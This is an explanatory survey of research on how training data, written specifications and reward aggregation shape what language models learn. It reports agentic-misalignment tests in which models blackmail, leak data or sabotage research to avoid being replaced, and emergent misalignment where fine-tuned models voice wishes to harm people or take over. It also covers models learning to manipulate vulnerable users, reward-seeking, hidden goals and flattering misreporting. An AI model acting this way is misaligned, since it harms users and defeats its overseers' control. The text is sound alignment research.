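If statements about an assistant can shape its behaviour, they might also determine which rule a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained the model on synthetic documents that discuss a written specification and the reasons behind it.

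The simplest experiment used opinions about cheese. Suppose a developer wants a model to value things that are cheap and easy to get, but has only chat transcripts with statements such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". These preferences fit the intended value, but they also fit a liking for American things, or a taste in cheese that reflects no broader value.

The researchers took two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model that had only been pretrained. They trained one copy on documents that explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by attachment to America. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese transcripts. Afterwards, the first copy consistently preferred more affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

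Both stages contributed to this result. Models trained on the documents and on general instruction data instead of the cheese transcripts showed the intended values less strongly. Similarly, in the question-formation experiments, the statements that networks copied affected which rule they learned for questions. But those statements only made one rule more useful for prediction, whereas these documents gave the model information missing from the ambiguous fine-tuning data by naming the value and connecting it to the cheeses.

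### Agents that learn they may be replaced

Li, Wichers and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem called agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent takes unethical actions to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or endangering an employee.

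The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, so the test was far out of distribution. The written specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust arguments that good ends justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The researchers compared the full method with fine-tuning alone, with and without written reasoning in the training conversations. The table gives the average rate of harmful behaviour for two Qwen models.

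| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents made a large difference to the first model and a smaller one to the second. The researchers also varied the amount of fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Adding the documents gave similar results with 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data, depending on the model and the type of fine-tuning.

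With enough fine-tuning on written reasoning, however, Qwen3-32B reached a rate near zero with or without the documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues conclude that the method might not add much to the heavy reasoning training that developers now use, though a harder test might reveal a difference. The documents may therefore mainly reduce the amount of fine-tuning needed to reach the same result. This comparison used only one random seed.

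They also compared three written specifications built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added subrules, and the third explained the values behind each rule. The two longer versions were the same length, and all three had the same amount of training data. Both longer versions led to less harmful behaviour than the rules alone.

The clearest difference was in policy misuse, the researchers' term for when a model reinterprets one of its own safety rules in its reasoning to justify a harmful action.

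| Written specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explained values | 2% | 0% |

A short rule can be as ambiguous as a set of demonstrations. An explanation can exclude the readings that would defeat the rule's purpose, as long as the explanation doesn't contradict the rule.

### Reasons and actions in Claude's training

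Anthropic found a similar effect when it tried to stop its models from blackmailing people in tests like these. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on situations much like the test, where the model had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept only the transcripts in which the model behaved well, but the training had surprisingly little effect.

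They then produced new transcripts by giving the model extra instructions, such as to be honest and open about its reasoning, and deleted them before training. The model took the same kinds of action in these transcripts but was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. In a further dataset, the user faced the ethical dilemma instead and asked for advice, and the model gave a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written specification. The table shows how often the trained models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

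| Fine-tuning data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good actions, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good actions with ethical reasons, about 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Good actions with ethical reasons, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | About 1% |

A transcript in which an agent doesn't blackmail anyone fits many rules. The agent might object to blackmail, or it might attend only to its assigned task. Both rules produce good behavior in the transcript, but they could lead to different actions when the only way to complete the task is to harm someone. If the transcript also includes the agent's reasons for not blackmailing anyone, the second rule fits less well.

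The quality of the reasons mattered too. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to match the constitution more closely, the rate rose to 19%. Training on advice also prepared the model better for unfamiliar situations. The model trained this way did best on a broader set of checks, while training on imitations of the test lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour on those checks.

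Kutasov and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved mainly because its safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so when it was given an unfamiliar task as an agent, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In one test, it misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They therefore tried to change these expectations directly by training models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour.

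These are a company's tests of its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that details of their training process may matter in ways they haven't documented. They also don't claim that the method would stop a model from learning to exploit a scoring system if training rewarded doing so.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

Models can also generalize from bad examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including answers that expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Others have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

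The effect also occurs with harmless data. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use old-fashioned names for birds and then behaved as if it were the 19th century in other contexts too, stating for example that the United States has 38 states. They argue that using the bird names is evidence that the speaker lives in that century, just as writing unexplained security holes is evidence that the speaker is malicious.

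In its strictest form, this theory treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating, in which each example changes the probabilities of different speakers. For example, before fine-tuning, the model might assign a probability of 90% to an honest expert, 9% to a careless programmer and 1% to a malicious programmer (these figures are invented).

| Speaker | Chance of a security hole in each answer | Probability after one insecure answer | Probability after five |
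|---|---|---|---|
| Honest expert | 0.1% | 6% | Almost 0% |
| Careless programmer | 10% | 60% | 0.3% |
| Malicious programmer | 50% | 34% | 99.7% |

Carelessness is the best explanation for a single insecure answer, but malice is far more likely after five in a row, because a careless programmer would probably have got some right.

A critic pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model* that the conclusion depends heavily on these figures. Most people who write insecure code mean no harm, so if the model had stayed well-behaved, supporters of the theory could have claimed that result as support too. One of the theory's authors replied that the security holes in the training data look deliberate because the answers introduce them for no apparent reason. The critic disagreed, saying that programmers often take such shortcuts out of laziness.

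The calculation can produce either result. If careless programmers also left a security hole in 50% of their answers, carelessness would stay nine times as likely as malice after any number of examples. Nobody has measured these rates in the pretraining text, so the theory doesn't clearly predict what training on insecure code will do. The critic asked for predictions made before the experiments, but accepted that the bird names are harder to explain away, since few people today use the old names.

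### Why a model doesn't learn only the narrow rule

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to give bad advice in general. Both rules fit the data equally well. In 2026, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that models learn the general rule more easily. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo's team found this by measuring how efficient and stable each solution is.

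A likely reason is that the narrow rule requires the model to learn an extra condition, which is to give bad advice only when the question is about medicine. Every training example is about medicine, so learning this condition never reduces the loss.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules for the size of the training steps. No run did much better on broad alignment tests while fitting the training data equally well. In most experiments, broad misalignment increased as the training loss fell. But the search used one model and one dataset, so it doesn't rule out that another method could find a narrow solution.

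Inferring a malicious speaker may also be only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The answers with the most negative votes caused broad misalignment, and those with the most positive votes caused it to a lesser degree. Popular answers are poor evidence of malice. Any fine-tuning on new material can weaken what a model learned earlier, so these models may have lost some of their safety training.

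Their comparison with pretrained models gives this explanation some support. Questions that drew more harmful answers from a model before its safety training also tended to draw more harmful answers after the narrow fine-tuning. But the correlation averaged only about 0.3, so the pretrained model's tendencies explain only a small part of the pattern.

### Is emergent misalignment predictable?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the misalignment is an ordinary kind of generalization, stronger for questions that resemble the training data. The word "emergent" suggests instead that nobody could have predicted these results from that data.

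A language model represents each prompt as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these lists for the training prompts and for 822 test prompts, using the model before its harmful fine-tuning. They measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. Another language model then rated the harmfulness of each of the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100.

In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean the closest prompts always drew the most harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. The researchers grouped the prompts in sets of up to 20 and reported the correlation from the network layer where it was strongest. Both choices can make the relationship look stronger than it is for individual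 prompts.

The format of the data also mattered. Li, Dai and colleagues wrote the same content either as a request for advice or as a programming task. For example, a question about what music the model likes became a request for a function that returns the model's favourite kind of music. Models trained on the programming versions showed 52.5% less broad misalignment on average. Most of the test questions were ordinary conversation, which is closer to the advice format.

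The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. As evidence, they compared the fine-tuned models with models they had only instructed to be evil. For the instructed models, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.08, but this average combines a correlation of −0.66 for one model and +0.69 for another. The results are good evidence against a persona that is equally evil in every context, but Marks and colleagues don't need to claim that, because a model could give a malicious persona a higher probability in some contexts than in others.

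Other results also suggest that the fine-tuned models haven't settled on one rule. When Li, Dai and colleagues added random fragments of text to the end of a question, the average harmfulness of the answers varied by 51 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Distance from the training data didn't predict these changes. A model that reliably followed a rule to harm people would keep giving harmful answers when random text was added.

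*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similar dependence on details of the training data. A small number of good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With the lengths matched, researchers could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment also changes substantially when different judges score the same answers, and that the usual test doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. It describes the reason for such broad generalization as still contested.

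### Inoculation prompting

If a model learns from what an example implies about the speaker, changing the context should change what it learns. In inoculation prompting, which two groups of researchers described in 2025, the developer trains the model on the same insecure code but changes the user's request to ask for it explicitly. Marks and colleagues report that the model doesn't become broadly misaligned. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, rather than for real bullying, which would teach the child to bully.

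The example with three programmers shows why the user's request matters. Suppose that when a user asks for insecure code, the honest expert and the careless programmer provide it 95% of the time and the malicious one always does. After five insecure answers, the probability that the programmer is malicious is only 1.3%, compared with 99.7% when the user didn't ask for insecure code. Because all three usually comply with the request, their answers barely distinguish them, and the result depends mostly on the model's initial preference for an honest speaker.

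This calculation also shows a weakness in the strict version of the theory, because the small difference between 95% and 100% accumulates. After 100 examples, the probability of malice would be about 63%. If fine-tuning were Bayesian updating, inoculation would work on large datasets only if an honest speaker complied almost as reliably as a malicious one. Marks and colleagues also consider the strict version too strong, for other reasons.

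Another explanation doesn't involve personas. The new request always appears with the insecure code, so the model can learn a context-dependent rule of writing such code only when someone asks for it. Both explanations predict good behaviour on ordinary questions, so the absence of broad misalignment isn't evidence for one over the other.

Kutasov and colleagues mention reversing the method by placing an instruction to "stop at nothing" before transcripts in which the model behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour more than the same transcripts did without the instruction. On the persona account, good behaviour despite an instruction to be ruthless is stronger evidence of good character.

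### Personas and rewards

Demonstrations show a model what to write, but reinforcement learning only scores what it has already written. An account of selection by reward, or behavioral selection, therefore starts with what each motive earns. A motive is likely to survive training if it was likely beforehand and it led to behaviour that scored well. A simple way to express this for two motives, A and B, is

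odds of B against A after training = odds before × e^(k × (average reward for B − average reward for A)),

where k measures how strongly training has favoured high reward.

Suppose a model starts out 100 times as likely to follow its written specification as to seek reward for its own sake. Seeking reward earns 0.05 more on average, because graders sometimes approve work that only looks good.

| Training pressure, k | More likely motive | Odds |
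|---|---|---|
| 0 | Following the written specification | 100 to 1 |
| 20 | Following the written specification | 37 to 1 |
| 100 | Seeking reward | 1.5 to 1 |
| 200 | Seeking reward | 220 to 1 |

If the two motives earn the same reward, the odds stay at 100 to 1 however long training continues. The feedback is then ambiguous, and the model's starting preferences determine the result. Persona selection can be read as a theory of those starting preferences, so the two accounts are partly compatible. They differ on how much the starting preferences still matter after a lot of reinforcement learning.

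The two accounts also suggest different motives to look for. According to Marks and colleagues, dangerous behaviour should come from familiar human traits, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, or from fictional AIs. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a standard example from stories about AI takeover. They think it very unlikely that any part of Claude's later training rewarded that goal. If training instead selects for reward, the motives to look for are those that score well, whether or not any human or fictional character has them. Examples are doing what the developer wants, seeking reward itself, and pursuing some proxy that accompanied reward in training.

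The experiments so far favour persona selection as an explanation of fine-tuning on demonstrations. The transcripts with and without ethical reasons showed the same good actions, so a scoring system that looked only at actions would have rated them equally. Yet the misbehaviour rate was about 3% after training on transcripts with reasons and about 15% after training on those without. In the cheese experiment, identical fine-tuning led to different values. But neither experiment put a model's starting preferences in conflict with a large reward. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness, which agreed with what the documents had taught.

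Even a model that uses personas could have a goal that none of them has. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Suppose a developer trains the model to answer questions well but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could answer as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case, the model would deceive its users even though neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics.

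Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. In one of their tests, a user describes a coin flip that will decide whether the Assistant gets a task it prefers or a harmful one. The user's message stops just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to continue it. It wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The pretrained model behind it showed no such preference across many variants of the test. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. That could mean that the persona influences everything the model writes, or that the model has preferences of its own.

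### Candidate goals for future systems

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) covers a wider range of outcomes. It accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, and forecasts the goals of Agent-3, a fictional AI trained mainly to complete difficult tasks, with a smaller amount of training on a written specification. Kokotajlo and two co-authors of the scenario, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each estimated the probability that each type of goal would feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. The probabilities add up to more than 100% because several types of goal can be prominent at once.

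| Goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the written specification requires | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intend, even where the document differs | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward, or whatever would be rewarded | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies for reward, or generally useful things such as resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
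| Something else, including ideas from fiction or moral reasoning | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The three authors disagree most about whether training teaches a system to pursue reward itself. The argument that it does is that any other goal will sometimes earn less reward than pursuing reward directly, and training will correct the difference each time. Kokotajlo replies that such occasions may be too rare to matter in a finite amount of training, and that another goal may match reward perfectly in every training situation. Kokotajlo adds that people learn partly through reward in the brain, but few of them care only about that reward. In new situations, reward from training no longer constrains what the system does, so its behaviour depends on which goals were easiest to learn.

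Training could change how a system interprets the words of its written specification. Suppose the specification requires honesty, but the system scores better when it presents its work in a flattering way. The system might come to treat misleading statements as honest as long as they are literally true. The specification would still describe the system's goal, but only under an interpretation that the developers would reject.

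This kind of change is hard to classify under persona selection. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter who cited *AI 2027* predicted that heavy reinforcement learning would gradually distort the Assistant's character instead of replacing it with another from the pretraining text. One of the theory's authors asked whether the result would still resemble any character in that text. If it didn't, knowledge of human personas would be less useful for predicting the system's behavior.

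Kokotajlo and his co-authors also estimated the chance that Agent-3 would compromise between these goals. In a weighted compromise, the system balances two goals in every decision, like a person who gives a tenth of their income to charity. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal under certain conditions and another the rest of the time. Kokotajlo's example is a company that maximizes profit and gives nothing to distant disaster relief, but devotes itself to relief work when a disaster happens nearby. The three estimated the chance of a weighted compromise at 40%, 90% and 80%. They all thought an if-else compromise was likely, with estimates of 80%, 90% and 80% respectively.

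## What does a learner do when its feedback conflicts?

When feedback conflicts, no simple rule satisfies all of it. The conflict can come from random noise, raters who want different things, or contradictory instructions. Noise and disagreement can produce identical data. If 60% of comparisons favour answer A over answer B, every rater might slightly prefer A and often make mistakes, or 60% of the raters might always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. Asking each rater the same question several times would help distinguish the two cases, because only raters in the first case would contradict themselves.

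Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that developers should check whether ratings reflect real opinions before combining them, since people often answer without holding an opinion or form one on the spot. In two datasets, inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions, so they didn't cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts.

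### Learning a reward from comparisons

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a numerical score, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

The Bradley–Terry formula connects the scores to the choices. If responses a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), the probability that a rater chooses a is

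P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average −log P of the choices raters made. If raters choose A four times as often as B, the same ratio as the 8% and 2% in the earlier stream, A's lead settles at log 4 ≈ 1.39.

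The formula treats disagreement as noise around a single scale that all raters share, and it works well when that is accurate. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every response, the learned scores usually rank the responses by their average value to the raters.

### Hidden disagreement and the Borda count

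The result changes when the raters differ and the reward model can't see how. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that the learned reward then ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to each other option, added up over those options. (They use an average instead of a sum, which gives the same order.)

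Suppose 60% of raters rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. The scores are

A: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
B: 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4
C: 0.4 + 0.0 = 0.4.

A beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, but B has the highest Borda score, so the learned reward puts B first.

This follows because the loss is lowest when each option's predicted win shares add up to the same total as its observed win shares. An option with a higher learned score always has a higher predicted total, so the learned scores must be in the same order as the Borda scores. If C's learned score is fixed at 0, A's is about 1.24 and B's is about 1.55.

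| Comparison | Raters who choose the first option | Prediction of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

With only one number per option, the model can't match all three rows. B's unanimous win over C raises B's score above A's, so the resulting order is B, A, C, which matches no rater's ranking. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that the Borda result also applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), as long as no penalty keeps the trained model close to the original. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

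The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of options is equally likely to come up for comparison. If raters only ever compared A with B, A would get the higher score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) therefore defines the Borda count relative to how often each response is sampled. Say that the developer draws both responses in each pair independently, and that C makes up a share c of the draws. B's score then exceeds A's by

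0.5c − 0.1,

so B comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the responses. A developer could change the winner by generating C less often, without any rater changing their mind.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 0.8 and A would come first.

Another consequence is that strong preferences get too little weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose mentioning the grants makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point each and the other 20% better off by 10 points each. On average, users gain 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but the learned reward is higher for leaving the grants out. No algorithm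 that learns only from comparisons between answers can always recover the average, because a choice doesn't show how strongly the rater prefers one answer to the other.

### Averages and majorities

An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows such a compromise in practice. They used a public dataset in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each half and on the combined data, without indicating which instruction a rater had followed. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

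| Training data | Scored the harmful response higher | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model was nearly as good as the first at judging helpfulness, but it favoured the harmful response to a quarter of the jailbreaks.

Developers can also impose the majority's rule before training starts. According to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), standard methods merge split votes into a single majority label. In the example with three options, this would turn each 60% vote for A into a unanimous one. The reward model would then learn the majority's ranking of A, B, C, and the minority would have no influence. Choosing the raters can have a similar effect. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model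 of this kind, it tended to reject raters who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time.

Networks that learn by predicting text also tend to follow the more common rule, if that rule is consistent. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained networks on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions either contained random errors or followed one false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov measured how a network divided its probability between the correct solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A network that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50%.

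When the errors were random, networks with 86 million weights favoured the correct solution 59% of the time. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, they favoured the correct solution about 49% of the time, so they had no preference for it. In a further test, when the false rule accounted for 60% of the solutions, networks favoured it in 72% of test pairs. When its share was 80%, they favoured it in 90%.

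The preference for correct answers over random errors is modest, and in this dataset it didn't appear in smaller networks. Krestnikov originally explained it by compression, arguing that networks favor whichever set of answers has the shorter description. His evidence came from comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. If a network gives the correct answer a 50% probability and divides the rest among ten wrong ones, the correct answer wins every such comparison, even though the network is equally likely to be right or wrong. When Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers, the evidence for compression disappeared, and he withdrew the claim. One consistent false rule with a different design also lost some probability to the correct answer, so making errors consistent doesn't always stop networks from favoring the correct answer.

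### Context-dependent rules and memorized exceptions

If the input shows whose preferences apply, a network can learn to satisfy both sides. The variational learner can't, because it keeps the same stable mixture of grammars no matter who is speaking.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. Some users were vulnerable to manipulation and rewarded it. Even when these users made up only 2% of the population, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Such a rule is hard to detect, since a developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

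A network can also learn a general rule and memorize the cases that break it. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers. They scored the first digit of each answer. After 4,000 steps, the network gave the correct digit for nearly all the additions, including those whose training labels were wrong. From about step 5,000, it began to memorize the wrong labels. By the end, it reproduced them almost perfectly and still answered new additions correctly.

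The network kept its general method alongside the memorized answers. For about half of the mislabelled additions, Du and colleagues could read the correct digit from the network's internal state at the third of its four layers, before the last layer produced the memorized one.

Much heavier noise can hide a rule that the network has learned. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on clock arithmetic with 113 numbers and made up to 80% of the training answers wrong. At that level, the networks often got new sums wrong, but the weights of each hidden unit contained a dominant wave pattern, as in the circuit earlier researchers had found for clock arithmetic. When Liu and Lu kept only this pattern, accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect.

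The network could still learn the correct rule because the wrong answers were spread over 112 possibilities. A false rule such as "add the numbers, then add one" fitted less than 1% of the examples, while the correct rule fitted 20%. Krestnikov's results suggest that the network would have learned a false rule instead if the other 80% had all followed it.

Stopping training early would have prevented memorization for Du and colleagues. In Liu and Lu's networks, however, accuracy on the wrong labels rose slightly faster than accuracy on the correct ones from the start.

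Memorizing exceptions also requires each input to have only one answer. A network can memorize a wrong answer to 3012 + 2473 if that problem appears once. If the problem appears with two different answers, as every problem did in Krestnikov's main experiment, the network can only split its probability between them.

### Contradictions in written specifications

Instructions can conflict even when a single developer writes all of them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts with over 300,000 queries. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that made it hard to respect both values, and versions in which the user clearly leaned towards one or the other. In one query,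 a user wants a paragraph telling a board meeting, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will save 50%.

The researchers put the queries to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. For each query, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible responses, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and then placed each model's response on this scale. The disagreement score was

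D = the larger of the two standard deviations of the models' scores, one for each value.

The threshold for high disagreement was a standard deviation of 1.5, which would result if half the models scored 5 on a value and the other half scored 2. More than 70,000 queries produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

To test whether disagreement revealed problems in a written specification, the researchers checked the responses of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three language models judged each response, which failed if a majority rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

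| Queries | At least one model failed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

All five OpenAI models failed on 0.7% of low-disagreement queries and 9.7% of high-disagreement queries. Varied responses should make it more likely that at least one complies, so if all of them fail, the document may not allow any response that satisfies every principle.

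The researchers found contradictions of this kind when they read the examples. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions but also restrict help that could be dangerous. When a user asks for risky information that has legitimate research uses, answering can violate the safety restrictions, and refusing can violate the assumption of good intentions.

Some conflicts don't lead models to disagree. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec tells them to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

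The judges often disagreed too. Any two gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, and their agreement was 0.42 on a standard scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. One response outlined a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. OpenAI's o3 judged it compliant because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet considered the omission a failure of accuracy. Some of the measured failures may therefore reflect how the judges read the document.

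Models from the same developer also tended to resolve conflicts in similar ways. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, OpenAI models favoured efficiency and professional excellence, and Gemini and Grok favoured emotional depth. Models from the same developer differed on some other values, including business effectiveness.

These differences don't show that contradictory instructions caused the models' priorities. The researchers acknowledge in a summary of the study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that pretraining data and other parts of training could also explain them. They add that the list of values came from Claude's conversations and that Claude models did most of the scoring, both of which could bias the results.

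### Remedies and their limits

A distributional reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, it predicts an average score μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The probability that a rater prefers a to b is then

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If raters disagree about a response, training can give it a wider range. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the predicted averages explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The model could therefore detect a conflict that nobody had labelled.

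Detecting the conflict didn't resolve it. Another version of the model, which gives a probability to each of several possible scores, favoured the harmful response to 32.1% of jailbreaks when the researchers used its average score. When they judged each response by a score near the bottom of its range, the rate fell to 13.4%. Accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2% with both methods. The researchers tested only the reward models, not a chatbot trained with them.

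This kind of caution suits harmful requests, where avoiding a bad outcome matters more than giving a slightly more helpful answer. It wouldn't help the students who need Pell Grants. Mentioning the grants has a low score for most users, so a rule based only on the lowest scores in the range would also leave the grants out.

Developers can instead learn separate rewards for different people. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a model that infers a new person's reward from a few of their choices. Separate rewards make sense for preferences about length or tone, but less so when a user wants help harming someone else. Williams and Carroll's results show that a model that can tell users apart may use that ability to manipulate some of them.

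An explicit order of priority, such as the Chain of Command in OpenAI's Model Spec, can settle a conflict between a developer's instruction and a user's, but not one between two principles of the same rank. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that the principle of assuming good intentions conflicted with safety restrictions, and that both were at the platform level, which OpenAI sets. A finer ranking could settle that conflict, but it wouldn't determine what a principle means, which was the problem with the home-school curriculum.

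A developer can also choose the voting rule deliberately. A Condorcet rule picks the option that beats every other in a pairwise vote, if there is one, so it would pick A in the example. That isn't obviously better, because A is the last choice of 40% of the raters, while B is nobody's last choice. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) lists other properties a developer might want, including resistance to strategic voting and to near-copies of an option. The Borda count lacks both. If C made up only a tenth of the responses in the example, its winner would be A, but adding enough near-copies of C would put B ahead.

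*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the choice of target as an open question. A developer could aim for the highest average benefit, a separate reward for each group, or a result that is acceptable to everyone, and it isn't clear when comparisons contain enough information to find any of these. Voting theory also assumes a fixed list of candidates. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a language model can give a vast range of responses and changes as developers collect more data. The options that raters compare therefore depend partly on what earlier raters preferred.

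## Can behaviour show which specification a system has adopted?

Good results on familiar inputs can't show which specification a system has adopted. To find out, a developer has to name the rival specifications and test the system on inputs where they require different behaviour.

### Designing the test

Friedl and colleagues use the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives temperature, rainfall and wind measurements from one station, and its developers check its answers against another station's. While every instrument works, the system's rule could be to report the actual wind or to repeat the reading on the wind gauge. If the gauge jams and always shows "no wind", the two rules give different answers whenever the wind blows.

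A developer could test the system by telling it about the fault, giving it the measurements from a stormy day and asking whether it was windy. If the system reports the actual wind, it should infer from the heavy rain and falling temperature that the day was windy, but if it repeats the gauge's reading, it should answer no.

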